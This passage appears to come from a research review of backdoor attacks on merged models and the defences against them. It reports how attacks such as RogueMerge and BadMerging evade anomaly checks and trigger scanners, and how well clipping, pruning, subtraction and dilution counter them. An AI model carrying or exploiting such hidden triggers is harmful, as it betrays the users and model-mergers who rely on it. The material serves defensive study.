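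Honest specialist models differ so much from one another that the direction of a malicious model's task vector does not look unusual either. *RogueMerge* reports each task vector's average cosine distance from the others, which is 1 when vectors are perpendicular. In the attack on harmful requests, the malicious vector scored 0.9634, within the honest vectors' range of 0.9625 to 0.9798. Grouping all the vectors into clusters gave a silhouette score of 0.02, on a measure that is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones.

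### Norm clipping, fine-tuning and distillation

Zhang and colleagues then tested general defences against RogueMerge. They report utility as the merged model's average performance relative to the base model, so 100% means no change. The utility column here is for the backdoor tests:

| Defence | Backdoor success (%) | Utility (%) | Prompt injection (%) | Harmful requests (%) | Confidential instructions (%) |
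|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 132 | 49 | 69.8 | 78 |
| Norm clipping, limit 1.5 | 80 | 130 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 67.7 |
| Norm clipping, limit 1.0 | 40.5 | 123 | 44 | 40.3 | 68.3 |
| Norm clipping, limit 0.5 | 0 | 112 | 36.7 | 29.5 | 66 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 98.3 | 132 | 49 | 58.3 | 77.3 |
| Distillation | 59.8 | 130 | 45 | 65.5 | 74 |
| Honest merge, no defence | 0 | 123 | 33–34 | 3–18 | 6–9 |

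Norm clipping at the middle limit cut the backdoor's success rate to about 40% but lowered utility by nearly 10 points. The tightest limit removed the backdoor but lowered utility by 20 points. Since the malicious vector was not unusually large, clipping probably worked by shrinking it, much as a smaller coefficient would.

This trade-off is less clearly prohibitive than Zhang and colleagues claim. The attacked merge's utility of 132% was unusually high because the attacker had also trained the model to perform well after merging. At the middle limit, the clipped merge matched the honest merge's 123%. Someone merging models who needed protection against this backdoor might accept the tightest limit, which left utility at 112%, 11 points below the honest merge but still above the base model.

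They also describe prompt injection as largely unaffected by clipping, which is true only of the two looser limits. At the tightest limit, the rate was 36.7%, only about 3 points above the honest merge's, and utility in that test was 121%. Clipping failed more clearly to prevent leaks of confidential instructions, which still occurred at a rate of 66% under the tightest limit.

In the fine-tuning test, the merger trained the attacker's model further on clean instruction data before merging it. This barely affected the backdoor, and more training did not help. Clean data never contain the trigger, so training on them puts little pressure on the model to change its response to the trigger, or on a gate to close. Distillation trains a model to imitate another one, here a smaller and weaker instruction-following model. It lowered the backdoor's success rate to about 60% but did little about the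 other weaknesses.

Pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, had mixed results. The person merging the models needed samples of the attack to decide which weights to remove. Success rates for prompt injection and harmful requests stayed at 45% and 63%, but the rate for confidential instructions fell from 78% to 37.3%, with almost no loss of utility. Zhang and colleagues say pruning reduced success only slightly, which doesn't fit that last result.

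Scanners that look for hidden triggers also failed. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's target output and scores how suspicious it is. It gave RogueMerge's target a score of 0.38, far below the detection threshold of 0.85. Neural Cleanse, a scanner for image classifiers, has a threshold of 2. BadMerging models averaged 1.2, and LoBAM models scored between 0.8 and 1.6.

Testing with hostile prompts can reveal RogueMerge's other three weaknesses unless the attacker also ties them to a trigger. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the merged model's rates on prompts without the trigger were within 3.5 points of the honest merge's. On prompts with the trigger, the attacks worked about as well as before.

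People who merge models can also defend the merged model while it is in use. Yuan and colleagues had another language model paraphrase every input to Merge Hijacking's merged model, which often removed the trigger word. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to between 38% and 45% with little loss of accuracy, but paraphrasing adds computation to every query. A second method, CleanGen, replaces suspicious output words with those of a trusted reference model. It stopped the model from giving the attacker's fixed answer, but accuracy on hate speech fell from 84.8% to 56.8%. When the attack instead made the model give the wrong label, about 70% of attacks still succeeded against CleanGen.

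Inspecting the submitted models one at a time has a further limit, because several models can each be harmless alone and harmful together.

### Defense-Aware Merging

A few researchers have designed defences specifically for merging. Most of this work is on image classifiers, and RogueMerge tests none of these defences, so it is unknown how well they would work against the newest attacks on language models.

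*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* proposes Defense-Aware Merging, which tries to find the parameters behind a backdoor without knowing the trigger. It repeats these steps:

1. It learns merging coefficients from unlabelled test images, using the same confidence objective as AdaMerging.
2. For each task, it searches for a change to the images that most disturbs the merged model. This change stands in for the unknown trigger.
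3. It updates one mask that marks parameters where the tasks interfere with each other.
4. It updates a second mask that marks parameters linked to the disturbance found in step 2.

Finally, it resets every parameter covered by either mask to its base-model value. The method assumes that parameters involved in a backdoor are especially sensitive to such disturbances. It also needs unlabelled images from every task, and the second mask inevitably removes some useful changes.

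In the main tests, two or four of the six merged CLIP models had TrojViT backdoors. The table gives the attack success rate on the attacked tasks and the accuracy on all six:

| Method | Two backdoored: success (%) | Two backdoored: accuracy (%) | Four backdoored: success (%) | Four backdoored: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.1 | 71.5 | 75.5 | 71.9 |
| AdaMerging, one coefficient per model | 99.5 | 72.3 | 73.8 | 69.6 |
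| AdaMerging, one per layer | 73.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 | 85.6 |
| Defense-Aware Merging | 64.5 | 85.2 | 34.0 | 85.9 |
| Honest models, unmerged | 33.2 | 91.2 | 22.4 | 91.2 |

Defense-Aware Merging reduced the attack's success rate by 8 to 9 points compared with AdaMerging's layer-by-layer version, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement over plain averaging came from learning a coefficient for every layer. Learning one coefficient per model did not help, and with two backdoored models the attack was slightly more successful than under plain averaging.

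The averages also obscure that the defence largely failed on satellite photographs, where the triggers still worked 86% of the time with two backdoored models and 83% with four. The average is lower with four models partly because it includes two extra tasks, on which ordinary layer-by-layer AdaMerging had already suppressed most of the triggers' effect.

The researchers also added a BadMerging attack to these merges. The average success rate across the six tasks rose only from 35.8% to 36.4% with two backdoored models, and from 36.1% to 37.1% with four. These small increases are encouraging, because a new backdoor that worked fully on one task would usually have raised the average much more. But a new backdoor could have gone unnoticed on the satellite photographs, where the success rate was already high.

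### Subtracting a backdoor vector

If adding a backdoor vector plants a backdoor, subtracting a similar one may weaken it. The defence in *Backdoor Vectors* relies on this. The merger deliberately trains a model with a simple trigger, such as a white square, subtracts a clean model for the same task, and then subtracts the resulting vector from the merge:

protected merge = merge − s × (merger's own backdoor vector)

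where s sets the strength. The merger does not need to know the attacker's data, trigger or target, but has to hope that the unknown backdoor resembles the homemade one. There is some evidence for this. The cosine between BadMerging's vectors and those of a simple attack was between 0.50 and 0.67 on three datasets, which is about as similar as the task vectors of two models trained for the same task.

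The researchers tested the defence on merges of ten models, all trained for the same task and each with a coefficient of 0.1. One had a backdoor. The table gives success rates for two homemade triggers:

| Attack and dataset | No defence (%) | White square subtracted (%) | Second pattern subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, ImageNet100 | 84.0 | 66.8 | 65.3 |
| BadMerging, CIFAR100 | 27.3 | 20.7 | 16.6 |
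| The paper's stronger attack, ImageNet100 | 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| The paper's stronger attack, CIFAR100 | 97.2 | 94.7 | 89.2 |

Accuracy fell by less than half a point in all of these tests. The defence reduces BadMerging's success rate by up to two fifths but hardly affects the stronger attack, which also uses only one malicious model. The researchers leave language models to future work.

BadMerging's 27.3% success rate without any defence is surprisingly low, given that it stayed above 90% in Zhang and colleagues' own tests on models trained for a single task. The rate also varied between runs of the later experiment, with a standard deviation of 12 points, so merging with nine honest models can weaken the attack, but not reliably.

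### Correcting the model's features

Subtracting a vector changes parameters directly, and a parameter involved in a backdoor may also serve an honest skill. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, try to avoid this by training an additional model to counteract the backdoor and merging it with the suspect merge:

protected merge = base + (1 − α) × merged task vector + α × corrective task vector

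The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the corrective model. Whoever merges the models needs a set of clean examples but does not have to know which contributor was malicious.

The training focuses on features, the values that each layer computes from an input. It relies on the rule that averaging the parameters of two models fine-tuned from the same base gives roughly the average of their features. The researchers can then train the corrective model to keep the features safe everywhere on the line between the two models, instead of guessing which parameters to change.

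Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on how badly this rule can fail:

error in the features ≤ α(1 − α)/2 × H × ‖δ‖²

Here ‖δ‖ is the distance between the two models' parameters, and H limits how sharply the features curve along the line between them. At α = 0.5 the limit is H‖δ‖²/8, which has the same form as Song and Zheng's bound on the error of an average. At α = 0.1 it is about a third as large, so a small correction is more predictable. As with FW-Merging's guarantee, an extreme-valued model would make this limit too large to be useful, so whoever merges the models would need to check sizes first.

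As in Defense-Aware Merging, the main difficulty is that whoever merges the models has no triggered examples. Zhu and colleagues create substitutes by finding changes that mislead the model. These can differ a lot from real triggered inputs, and training on them can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. To limit this, they leave the images unchanged and learn additional inputs to the network that disturb its features while preserving the image's meaning. They report strong protection for fully fine-tuned models and for adapters, but the method still depends on how closely the substitutes imitate the real trigger.

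### Merging with clean models

A simpler defense is to dilute backdoors deliberately. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed merging a suspect model with other models for the same task, so that parameters from clean models, or even from models with different backdoors, weaken each backdoor. This does not require knowing which model is malicious, but it does require at least two models for each skill.

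*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* tested this against TrojViT by adding a clean model for each attacked task. With two backdoored models, simple averaging with the clean counterparts gave an average attack success rate of 29.5% over all six tasks, compared with 35.8% for Defense-Aware Merging without them. Combining Defense-Aware Merging with the clean counterparts lowered the rate to 24.5%, about the same as the 24.8% for unmerged clean models. Against this older attack, adding a second model for the same task was therefore at least as effective as the more complicated defence.

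The ten-model merges in *Backdoor Vectors* are a much harder test of the same idea, because each malicious model was merged with nine clean ones trained for the same task. A basic BadNets backdoor succeeded in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. BadMerging still succeeded in 84% of cases on ImageNet100, and the stronger attack succeeded in 97% on CIFAR100 and almost 100% on ImageNet100.
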